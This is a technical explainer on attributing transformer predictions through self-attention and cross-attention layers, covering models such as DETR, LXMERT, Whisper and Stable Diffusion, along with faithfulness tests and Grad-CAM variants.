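# Interpreting transformers that mix self-attention and cross-attention

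## Attention layers and attribution: the basics

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and updates them through layers of attention, an operation in which each vector takes in a weighted mixture of others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and engineers have since applied it to speech, images and combinations of the two with text. Many transformers handle more than one sequence, such as a source sentence and the translation produced so far, or the words of a question and pieces of the photograph it is about. Such models contain self-attention layers, in which vectors draw on others in the same sequence, and cross-attention layers, in which they draw on vectors from another sequence.

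To find out why a transformer gave a particular output, researchers often trace it back through the attention layers to the input. Most of this work has dealt with self-attention. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of studies published between 2020 and early 2024, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) noted that cross-attention layers remain hard to interpret and that the field has no common system of evaluation.

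### Tokens, streams and one row of attention

A token is the unit that a transformer works on. In text, it is a word or a piece of a word. In images, it can be a patch or a detected object region. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) distinguishes encoders that cut the picture into square patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, from encoders that first run an object detector and make one token from each region it finds. The model represents each token as a vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, and every layer updates that vector. A stream is a sequence of token vectors with one origin, such as the words of a question or the regions of an image.

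An attention layer multiplies the token vectors by learned matrices to produce three kinds of vector: queries, keys and values. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. With the queries stacked as rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the calculation is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

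where d is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax exponentiates each entry and divides it by the sum of its row, so every row of A consists of positive weights that add up to 1. The matrix A is the attention map. It has one row per query token and one column per key token.

Suppose a single query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Since d is 4, dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the row of attention weights, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for this query is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335).

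Dividing by √d changes the map a good deal. Without it, the same row would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow with the vectors' dimension d. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Large scores push the softmax towards putting all its weight on one entry, where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

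Self-attention and cross-attention share this formula. In the notation of *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), the queries come from an input X and the keys and values from an input Y, each through its own learned matrix; self-attention is the case X = Y. The visible difference is in the shape of the map. A question of 10 tokens attending to itself has a 10 by 10 map, while the same question attending to 36 image regions has a map of 10 by 36. (A finer classification goes by where the content of each input originated, since a stream that has been through cross-attention no longer holds material from one source only.)

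### What else a layer contains

A transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads with queries and keys of length 64, concatenated the 8 outputs, and multiplied the result by another matrix to produce an output of the model's width, 512. One layer therefore has 8 attention maps, and anyone who wants a single map per layer has to decide how to combine them.

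The residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a token keeps its earlier content and attention only adds to it. Layer normalization then rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately, applying two linear maps with a simple nonlinearity between them. Attention is the only one of these parts that moves information between tokens, which is the main reason tracing methods start from it. These methods call for some caution because the other parts still change the effect of that information after it arrives.

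### Three models that recur

The translation transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has a 6-layer encoder and a 6-layer decoder. The encoder applies self-attention to the source sentence. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer applies self-attention to the tokens produced so far, then cross-attention from those tokens to the encoder's final output, then a feed-forward block. During training the full translation is available, so a mask sets the self-attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights zero, so each new token depends only on the source sentence and the tokens before it.

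*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) describes DETR, an object detector that takes an image and returns a set of labelled boxes. A convolutional network reduces the image to a grid of feature vectors, 32 times coarser than the pixels in each direction, so an image of 800 by 1,333 pixels gives a grid of about 25 by 42, or roughly a thousand image tokens. Six encoder layers apply self-attention to these tokens. The decoder, also of six layers, starts from 100 learned vectors called object queries. Unlike the translation decoder, it processes all its tokens in parallel. A small network then maps each query's final vector to either a class and a box or the label "no object". According to *End-to-End Object Detection with Adaptive Clustering Transformer* (2020), each decoder layer has 8-head self-attention among the object queries, 8-head attention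 from the queries to the encoder output, and a feed-forward block. That paper calls the middle step co-attention, a term other authors reserve for cross-attention running in both directions.

Carion and colleagues have evidence that self-attention among object queries affects which detections the model reports, so it matters even to someone who only wants to know which part of the image produced a detection. They took the predictions after each decoder layer and applied the usual clean-up step of older detectors, which deletes boxes that overlap too much. This helped after the first layer, when the queries had not yet exchanged any information about the image, but slightly hurt at the last layers, where it deleted correct detections. Their explanation is that self-attention lets the queries suppress duplicates of one another. Whether a given query reports a cat or "no object" can then depend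 on the other 99 queries.

LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019) answers questions about images using three encoders: 9 self-attention layers for the words, 5 for the image (called object-relationship layers), and 5 cross-modality layers that combine the two streams. A separate object detector supplies exactly 36 regions per image, and each region becomes one token made from its visual features and box coordinates. Each cross-modality layer first applies cross-attention in both directions, words to regions and regions to words, with both computed from the previous layer's output. It then applies self-attention and a feed-forward block within each stream. The final vector of a special token at the start of the question summarizes the question and image together, and a classifier uses it to choose the answer.

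DETR and LXMERT are prominent in this area because *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) used them to test the first attribution method meant to cover every kind of attention layer. Later work kept them so that results could be compared. The experiments in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) still use the same two models. Both are small and old by 2026 standards, and results on them may not carry over to larger models.

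### What attribution asks

An attribution scores each input token by how much it contributed to one chosen output. In DETR, that output is a single detection. If the model finds a cat and a remote control in the same photograph, each detection needs its own attribution because each comes from a different object query. In LXMERT, the output is an answer such as "yes", and the scores cover both question tokens and image regions. In translation, the output is the next word.

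The scores also cover only the transformer's input tokens. An attribution for LXMERT can rank the 36 regions that the detector supplied, but it cannot show why the detector chose them, and an object that the detector missed has no token to score.

Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads learn different tasks, some of them apparently related to syntax, but a researcher can study what such a head does over thousands of sentences without explaining any one prediction. Chefer and colleagues make a similar distinction about an earlier method that measures how much each head matters. The method does not carry the scores back to the input, so it does not show which tokens were relevant to a prediction, even if a head is indispensable for nearly every sentence.

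An attribution can make sense to people without being right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that is wrong about the model leaves the judge worse off than one that looks odd. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since someone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness in terms of the model's behaviour on a particular input, which is easier to test than its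 reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so one can always find an input on which the explanation fails. It is more useful to ask how far one can rely on it for a given model and task.

### The perturbation test

The standard test of a heatmap removes inputs and measures how the output changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* because they thought the field had no objective measure of heatmap quality. They use the heatmap to rank image regions, destroy the regions from the most relevant down, and record how fast the classifier's score falls. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly.

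Chefer and colleagues adapted the test to two streams. They drew 10,000 random examples from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about images, and computed an attribution for each. They then removed the tokens of one stream step by step, leaving the other intact, and measured the model's accuracy at each step. They ran both positive perturbation, which removes the most relevant tokens first and should make accuracy drop steeply, and negative perturbation, which removes the least relevant first and should preserve accuracy for as long as possible. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of tokens removed, which should be small for positive perturbation and large for negative perturbation.

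For example, suppose accuracy is 70% on intact inputs and falls to 50, 45, 42 and 40% as 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the image tokens are removed in the positive order. Averaging the accuracies at the two ends of each step, then averaging the four results, gives an area of 48. If the accuracies in the negative order are 69, 66, 58 and 40%, the area is 62. Both curves start at 70% and end at 40% because the order makes no difference when none or all of the tokens are removed.

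The invented example ends at 40% because accuracy never reaches 0% in Chefer and colleagues' tests, even with every token of one stream removed. They point out that the model can still give a reasonable answer from the other stream. The effect is large on VQA, where a system that receives only the question scores 44.3% in Tan and Bansal's comparison, against 72.5% for LXMERT. Because accuracy stays well above 0%, the differences between methods are smaller. In the invented example, an attribution so good that accuracy fell to 40% at the first step would still have an area of about 44, only 4 points better than the 48 above.

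The two orders need not agree on which method is better. When Chefer and colleagues ran the test on an image classifier that has only self-attention, their method beat an earlier one of their own in the negative order, with an area of 54.61 against 54.16, and lost to it in the positive order, with 17.32 against 17.03. These gaps are tiny. But there is a principled reason to expect such splits, and it shows most clearly in two related measures that compare the model's score s on the full input x with its score on an altered one. For a set R of tokens that an explanation names as important,

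comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose two overlapping image regions both show the cat, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 as long as either is present. An explanation that names only the first region has a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, because that region alone supports the answer. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, no better than for a region the model ignores. Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the definition of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices for the intended use.

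The problem with the cat stems from an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind all heatmaps, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Removing parts of the input creates a second problem. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) warns that a photograph with half its regions missing may be unlike anything in the training data. A fall in accuracy may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than the loss of evidence. Comparing several methods on the same model with the same removal procedure reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because different rankings produce different damaged images.

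For DETR, Chefer and colleagues instead turned each attribution into a mask of the detected object and compared it with outlines drawn by human annotators. This is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a detector may well use the water around a boat to recognise the boat, and a faithful attribution that marked the water would score lower. Cui and colleagues raise a separate concern that the test's results depend heavily on the threshold that converts scores into a mask.

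## Kinds of attention layer by the source of their inputs

A method that traces a prediction back through an attention layer must account for where the layer's queries, keys and values come from. Cui and colleagues call a layer homogenous if all three come from the same source, and heterogenous if they do not.

### Types A, B and C

Type A is self-attention within a stream that has not yet received information from another, as in DETR's encoder. Type B is cross-attention. Type C is self-attention in a stream that has already been through cross-attention. A type C layer's queries, keys and values all come from the same vectors, but Cui and colleagues count the layer as heterogenous because those vectors already combine two sources.

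Types A and C can run the same code and differ only in what information the layer moves. For example, one object query in DETR's second decoder layer might put a self-attention weight of 0.3 on another. The other query's vector already holds some image content from the first layer's cross-attention, perhaps from the region around a cat's ear, and the second layer passes some of that content on. A method that treated the layer as plain self-attention would attribute the contribution to the other object query and miss the image region it came from.

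On a strict count, the three models from the previous section contain these numbers of attention operations:

| Model | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation transformer | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| DETR | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| LXMERT | 14 | 10 | 10 |

The first two models have six encoder layers, and their seventh type A operation is the decoder's first self-attention, which runs before the decoder receives any encoder content. LXMERT's counts of ten come from its five cross-modality layers, which each have two cross-attention and two self-attention operations.

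Type B covers two different situations. In DETR, the encoder output receives no information from the object queries, so cross-attention in every decoder layer reads only image content. LXMERT updates both streams at every cross-modality layer. By the second of these layers, the image stream already contains information from the question, so when words attend to image regions, the values they receive come partly from the text.

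### Three whole architectures

Chefer and colleagues sort whole models, rather than layers, into three groups. Models in the first group, such as VisualBERT, join text and image tokens into one sequence, with a separator token between them, and use only self-attention. Models in the second, such as LXMERT, keep two streams and combine self-attention with co-attention. The third group is encoder-decoder models, such as DETR.

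For a question of 10 tokens and an image of 36 regions, LXMERT has four kinds of attention map: words to words (10 by 10), regions to regions (36 by 36), words to regions (10 by 36) and regions to words (36 by 10). Joining the same tokens into one sequence gives a single 46 by 46 map, whose 2,116 entries match those of the four smaller maps one for one. An encoder-decoder model has only three kinds because its encoder never attends to its decoder, so Chefer and colleagues' method does not need to track how much decoder content the encoder tokens hold.

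The joined sequence doesn't fit Cui and colleagues' types very well. Its queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, which suggests type A. But that sequence contains two sources from the start, and after one layer most of its tokens combine both sources, which suggests type C. Type C, however, requires an earlier cross-attention layer, and there isn't one. This doesn't affect their experiments on DETR and LXMERT, but it matters for newer models, many of which join their sequences. One solution is to classify the blocks of the attention map instead of the layer, so that entries where a word attends to a region count as cross-attention even inside a self-attention layer.

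### What each stream can contribute

Leaving out the separate heads, the output matrix and normalization, a cross-attention layer updates token i of the querying stream like this:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i before the layer, vⱼ is the value of token j in the other stream, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The querying stream affects the sum only through the weights (the query route). The residual connection keeps that stream's own content in the term xᵢ. The other stream helps set the weights through its keys and supplies all the content of the sum through its values (the value route).

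Suppose an image has two regions, a red bus with the value (1, 0) and a green tree with the value (0, 1). In the question "What colour is the bus?", the word "bus" might produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the layer adds (0.9, 0.1) to that word's representation. If the question asks about the tree instead, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, and the layer adds (0.1, 0.9). Changing one word of the question swaps the two numbers, even though the layer adds only information from the image. If both regions had the value (1, 0), changing the question could not affect what the layer adds, because any weights that add up to 1 would give the same average.

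It is therefore debatable how much credit the word should get for the image content it selected. Chefer et al. (2021) include the querying stream's earlier mixing when they update the scores at a cross-attention layer, while Cui et al. (2026) follow only the content because they argue that the attention map already reflects the interaction.

The residual connection also matters more in cross-attention. In self-attention, a token can attend to itself, so its content can pass through both the attention and the residual connection. In cross-attention, the token is not among the keys, so without the residual connection the layer would replace a word's vector entirely with a mixture of image regions.

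### The softmax budget

In cross-attention, all of a token's attention weight goes to the other stream. Even if nothing in the image is relevant to a word such as "the", its weights over the 36 image regions still add up to 1. The layer can keep the effect small only if the values are small or largely cancel out. If the text and image are joined into one sequence, the same word can put nearly all its weight on other words.

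Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models*, worked out exactly how the two cases relate. Take a text token in a joined sequence, and let sⱼ be the score of its query against token j. Let Z_V be the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the image tokens and Z_T the same sum over the text tokens. The softmax divides every term by Z_V + Z_T, so the output is

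Σ_image exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / (Z_V + Z_T) + Σ_text exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / (Z_V + Z_T)

Multiplying and dividing the first sum by Z_V, and the second by Z_T, turns this into

output = α_V × (cross-attention to the image alone) + α_T × (self-attention to the text alone)

where α_V = Z_V / (Z_V + Z_T) and α_T = 1 − α_V. There is no approximation in this. A row of a joined sequence is a cross-attention row and a self-attention row, each with weights that add up to 1, blended in proportions that the scores determine. The proportions differ for every query, head and layer.

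Each stream's share of the attention weight also depends on how many tokens it has. Suppose there are 256 image tokens with a score of 0 and 10 text tokens with a score of 3. The exponentiated scores then sum to 256 for the image (Z_V) and about 201 for the text (Z_T), so the image gets 56% of the weight even though every text token has a higher score than every image token. With 64 image tokens and the same scores, the image's share would be 24%. In a separate cross-attention layer, it would be 100% in both cases.

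Researchers often report such shares for models with joined sequences. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages each generated token's attention over all heads and layers, then divides it among the image, the prompt and the tokens generated so far, whose shares sum to 1. The same calculation would be useless on a cross-attention layer, where the image's share is always 1. When self-attention and cross-attention are separate layers, a token's attention sums to 1 in each, and the layers' relative influence depends on the size of the vectors they add to the token.

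The fixed budget is a property of the standard softmax, and engineers can change it. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, use a version with an extra 1 in the denominator:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σᵤ exp(sᵢᵤ))

Four tokens with scores of 0 would each get a weight of 0.25 from the standard formula. Here they each get 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is not assigned to any token. If all four scores drop to −7, the weights add up to less than 0.004. Gu and colleagues need this because they train their models to suppress image tokens by lowering the tokens' scores. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a row doesn't change the output of the standard softmax, so it could never suppress all the tokens at once.

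### Joined sequences under a causal mask

Most language models hide later tokens with a causal mask, like the one in the translation decoder. Kuo and colleagues point out that when an image comes before the text, the mask leaves three of the four attention blocks: image to image, text to image, and text to text. Image tokens can't attend to text tokens. Although the model formally uses only self-attention, information passes between the two streams only from image to text, as it passes only from encoder to decoder in DETR.

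The order of the prompt can change how many blocks are active. In Google's Gemma 3, according to Gu and colleagues, image tokens attend to one another in both directions but attention is otherwise causal, so image tokens can attend to text before the image but not to a question after it. The same layers can therefore have three active blocks or four, depending on where the user puts the image. A method that assumes image tokens carry no information from the text is safe only if the image comes first.

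It is hard to say how much the missing block affects what the model can do. Gu and colleagues trained a small module to delete image tokens partway through Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2, a related encoder-decoder model whose image tokens do take in the question. With 80% of the image tokens deleted, Gemma 3 scored 68.8 on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, when the module chose the tokens and 62.2 when a rule based on attention weights did. T5Gemma 2 scored 63.0 with the module and 51.8 with the rule. The module in Gemma 3 could evidently choose useful tokens without any information about the question. But Gu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on chart questions, so it may just have learned which parts of a chart people tend to ask about.

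Kuo and colleagues altered the blocks separately. They made each image token attend only to itself, since the image encoder had already mixed the image tokens. They also removed position information from the text-to-image block, where it had caused words further from the image to give the image less weight. A 7-billion-parameter model with these changes scored 82.9 on VQA-v2, a later version of the VQA questions, against 80.3 for an otherwise identical model with ordinary self-attention. This supports treating the blocks as separate mechanisms, though the comparison tests both changes together. The text-to-image block still differs from a true cross-attention layer in that it uses the same learned matrices as the rest of the map.

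### Gated cross-attention

A gate scales what a cross-attention layer adds. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, took a finished language model, froze its weights, and inserted new cross-attention layers through which the text could draw on images. Each new layer multiplies its output by tanh(a) before adding it to the token, where a is a single learned number:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + tanh(a) × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

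Training starts with a = 0, so the new layers add nothing and the model behaves exactly like the original language model. If a grows to 0.1, the layer adds about 10% of its output, and at a = 1 about 76%. The softmax doesn't depend on the gate, so even at a = 0 every cross-attention row adds up to 1 and may favour particular parts of the image, though it has no effect on the output. A gated layer is still type B, but interpreting its attention map also requires the gate's value.

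Flamingo also complicates tracing because the text doesn't attend to the image encoder's output directly. An intermediate module starts from 64 learned vectors, lets them cross-attend to the image features, and passes only the results to the language model. Each cross-attention weight in the language model therefore applies to one of 64 mixtures of image features rather than to a location in the image, so a tracing method has to go through another cross-attention step to reach the image.

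Second, when a prompt contains several images, each word cross-attends only to the most recent one. Content from earlier images reaches the word through the language model's self-attention to words that followed those images. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked better than letting every word cross-attend to all previous images. This design is also a clear reason to have a type C, because the first image can influence a word that comes after the second image, but no cross-attention map between the first image and that word shows this influence.

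Meta's models follow the same general plan. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a language model with a layer of cross-attention to the image after every fourth self-attention layer. These cross-attention layers add about 100 billion parameters to the largest version, which has 405 billion without them. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as a model that uses image features as the keys and values of cross-attention layers.

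### Merged and joint attention

T5Gemma 2 puts the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention under one softmax. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, call this merged attention. If X holds the m decoder tokens and H the n tokens of the encoder's final output, the layer computes

Q = XW_q, K = [X; H]W_k, V = [X; H]W_v

where [X; H] is X with H stacked below it. The map has m rows and m + n columns, and a mask hides later decoder tokens. Each row has a single budget for both streams.

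The queries in this layer come from one source and the keys and values from two, so none of the three types describes the whole layer. The formula of Kuo and colleagues still applies, since it holds for any softmax over two groups of tokens. Each row is a blend of type B attention to the encoder output and self-attention among the decoder tokens, which is type C from the second layer on. A method that can handle both parts could treat them separately if it keeps their proportions in the blend.

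Merged attention differs from self-attention over an ordinary joined sequence. In Gemma 3, every layer of the language model updates the image tokens, whereas in T5Gemma 2, every decoder layer uses the same encoder output H, which the decoder never updates. H also already mixes the image and the question, because all encoder tokens can attend to one another. An attention weight on an image position in H may therefore bring in content from the question.

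Zhang and colleagues adopted the design mainly to save parameters and to make it easier to start from Gemma 3's weights. In their test on an earlier model of the same family, merging cut the parameter count by 6.5% and lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 47.5. They also tried to save computation by keeping cross-attention in only one of every six decoder layers, but rejected this because the score fell to 46.5.

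Joint attention is a related design for diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. Text and image tokens have their own learned matrices, but their queries, keys and values go into one attention calculation. Both streams therefore attend to both streams under one softmax, and all four blocks of the attention map are active. The formula of Kuo and colleagues applies to both the text rows and the image rows, because it doesn't depend on which matrices produced the scores. After the first layer, both streams contain information from both sources, so the design is closer to LXMERT than to DETR. Transformers are fairly new as denoising networks. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe earlier image generators that combined a text encoder with a convolutional denoising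 network, and name Stable Diffusion 3 among the more recent models that use a transformer instead.

### What current models use

Most recent vision-language models use joined sequences. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, call this token insertion, describe it as the dominant approach, and note that cross-attention models have become scarce. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL, for example, as a decoder-only language model with image patches projected into its vector space. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 also take images as extra tokens in the prompt. Llama 3.2 and T5Gemma 2 are exceptions.

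Cross-attention is now attractive mainly because it uses less memory and compute, especially for video, since image tokens don't pile up in the sequence that the model has to store. In a streaming test by Böhle and colleagues, a cross-attention model processed 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for a model using token insertion, and used about a fifth of the memory.

Böhle and colleagues also asked why cross-attention models usually score lower than token-insertion models, and identified five differences between the designs. Cross-attention layers have their own parameters and are added on top of the self-attention layers. In them, text attends only to the image and not to other text tokens, and each word attends only to the latest image. The image tokens also stay the same from layer to layer. When the researchers trained both designs in the same way from the same 2-billion-parameter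 language model, cross-attention scored only 1.5% lower on average. Adding the preceding text tokens to the keys and values, so that text and image share one attention budget much as in T5Gemma 2, made little difference to the average.

The gap was larger on some tasks. Converting Qwen2.5-VL to cross-attention while training little besides the new layers lowered its score on questions about infographics from 75.1 to 57.4. On most other tests the loss was small. So a designer can usually switch between separate and shared budgets with little loss of accuracy, but the switch changes what the attention weights mean.

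Some tracing is easier because many models join their inputs into one sequence. Lin and colleagues conclude that methods from language models carry over to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments, particularly where a model treats visual and textual inputs alike. Chefer and colleagues need only their self-attention rule for VisualBERT. Llama 3.2 also requires a rule for type B layers, as do translation models and object detectors with a separate encoder and decoder.

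## What cross-attention weights show by themselves

The simplest way to interpret a cross-attention layer is to read its map as an attribution, treating the columns with the most weight as the inputs that mattered. The model already computes these weights, so this takes almost no extra work. Engineers use this method to get word timestamps from speech recognizers. Researchers use similar maps to show which part of a generated image corresponds to a word, or which part of a photograph supports an answer.

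### Timestamps in speech recognition

Whisper, a speech recognizer from OpenAI, is an encoder-decoder transformer. Its encoder produces one vector for every 20 ms of audio, and its decoder cross-attends to those vectors as it writes the transcript token by token. Attention-based timestamps depend on the assumption, stated in *CrisperWhisper* (2024), that the cross-attention weights indicate which audio frames were important for decoding the current token.

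To turn weights into times, the software stacks the rows for all tokens, averages the maps of some chosen heads, and runs dynamic time warping, an algorithm that finds the best path through the map from the first token and frame to the last. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, give the cell for token i and frame j a cost of

c(i, j) = −A(i, j) / ‖A(·, j)‖

where A is the averaged map and ‖A(·, j)‖ is the length of its column j. The algorithm adds this cost to the lowest running total among the three cells from which a path can arrive: one token back, one frame back, or one step back in both. A high weight lowers the cost, so the path follows the heaviest cells. But the path can only move forward, so every token gets a start and an end in the right order even if the map is mostly noise.

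The result depends heavily on which heads are used. The medium-sized Whisper has 384 cross-attention heads in its decoder. Yeh and colleagues tested several selections of heads on TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences with hand-labelled speech sounds, and counted a word as correct if its predicted end fell within 50 ms of the labelled one. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries that the method finds.

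| Source of the timestamps | Output tokens | F1 at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of heads in Whisper's official release | Word pieces | 41.2 |
| Average of the upper half of the decoder layers | Word pieces | 64.0 |
| Best single head for each recording | Word pieces | 76.0 |
| Ten heads with the most concentrated weights | Characters | 80.7 |
| Best single head for each recording | Characters | 90.4 |
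| Montreal Forced Aligner, a conventional alignment tool | Speech sounds | 91.0 |

The two rows for the best single head are upper limits, because finding that head requires the correct answer. They still show that accurate alignments exist in Whisper, and that they are concentrated in a small number of heads. With word pieces, the best head was one of the same 20 in 72% of the recordings. For the rows with characters, the researchers fed Whisper's own transcript back into the decoder one letter at a time. The audio and the words stayed the same, but the maps became much sharper. A blurred map may therefore reflect how the text is split into tokens as much as how the model uses the audio.

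Accurate timestamps also don't show that an attribution is faithful. The labels record when the speaker said a word, but the model may use other parts of the recording to recognise it, such as earlier words that help it decide between "two" and "too". If it does, a map that marked those earlier words would be more faithful but would give worse timestamps. Choosing heads because they match the labels therefore selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

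Attention may no longer be the best way to get timestamps alone. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, trained Whisper to output each word's start and end as extra tokens, using only human-marked boundaries. The average error on TIMIT was 11.6 ms, compared with 18.2 ms for the best published system under the same protocol.

### Word heatmaps in image generation

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator whose convolutional denoising network cross-attends to the words of the prompt. Here the image positions supply the queries and the words supply the keys and values, so a word's heatmap is a column of the attention map rather than a row. Each position's weights add up to 1 over the prompt, so a higher weight on one word leaves less for the others.

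The method, called DAAM, adds up the weights for word k at each image position (x, y):

D_k(x, y) = sum of F_k(x, y) over all layers, heads and denoising steps

where F_k is one head's map for the word, enlarged to the size of the image. Tang and colleagues had practical reasons for using attention. Gradients would have required a separate backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step, and even small changes to the input produced a very different image, which left nothing to compare.

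They tested the heatmaps for nouns by keeping all pixels with at least 40% of the maximum score and comparing the resulting mask with a hand-drawn outline. They measured intersection over union, the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. On 100 images made from realistic prompts, DAAM averaged 64.8% for common object classes, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole image and 80.8% to 84.0% for three networks trained to outline those classes. For other kinds of words, fifty raters judged how well the highlighted area reflected the word, and on average they rated the maps for adjectives and verbs close to "good".

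Like the mask comparison for DETR, both tests measure plausibility. The study's results on adjectives are closer to a test of faithfulness. The heatmaps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they modified, and when the researchers held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the entire image changed. This experiment supported the broad heatmaps, which a human judge might have rated poorly.

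Researchers have continued this practice after moving on from the original model. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes cross-attention as a common mechanism for editing and interpreting generated images. DAAM averages over all heads, whereas *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only heads that respond to the visual concept in question. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues considered these maps well studied in convolutional generators but still an open area of research in diffusion transformers.

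### Grad-CAM on cross-attention maps

DAAM's weights do not depend on the output being explained. Grad-CAM, a 2017 method for convolutional image classifiers, uses gradients to make its weights depend on the output. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, each with a value for every image position. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions and uses that average as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero.

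A cross-attention layer has no such channels, but its heads can take their place. For word j, image patch i and head h, with Aʰ as the head's attention map and y as the score to be explained, the calculation becomes

w(h, j) = average over patches i of ∂y/∂Aʰ(j, i)

L(j, i) = max(0, Σₕ w(h, j) Aʰ(j, i))

A head now counts for more if increasing its weights would raise the score, and counts negatively if increasing them would lower it. A common alternative multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient (gradient weighting) before adding up the heads.

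These choices can change which patch scores highest, even for the same word, layer and prediction. Suppose a word attends to three patches through two heads, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first head and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the second. The plain average is 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45, so the third patch scores highest. Suppose also that the gradients are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 in the first head and −0.4 throughout the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each head, to 0.5 and −0.4, and gives scores of 0.31, 0.06 and 0, so the first patch scores highest. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient instead gives 0.03, 0.14 and 0, so the second patch scores highest.

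In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited how 175 papers handled such choices when applying Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer for images. Only 26 justified their adaptation or stated which earlier one they followed, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited only a software repository. The 26 papers contained 13 distinct adaptations. The most widely copied, which eight papers followed, came from ALBEF, a 2021 vision-language model.

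Vision-language models, the subject of 54 of the papers, add further choices. The score y might be the similarity of image and text, the probability that they match, or the score of one answer. Researchers also have to choose a word or a way of pooling words, a layer, and a point at which to combine the heads. Wall and colleagues computed maps for every word and every cross-attention layer of BLIP, which predicts whether a caption matches an image, and found that the highlighted area changed with both the word and the layer. Middle layers tended to give compact areas, while in later layers the maps of ordinary words could blur or vanish.

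The maps vanish because BLIP computes its matching score from a special summary token. A late layer's update to the word "dog" therefore has little or no path to the score, and its gradient approaches zero. One remedy is to take the head weights from the summary token's gradients and apply them to the attention map of "dog". This gives a visible heatmap, but the weights then describe the heads' effect through the summary token rather than through "dog".

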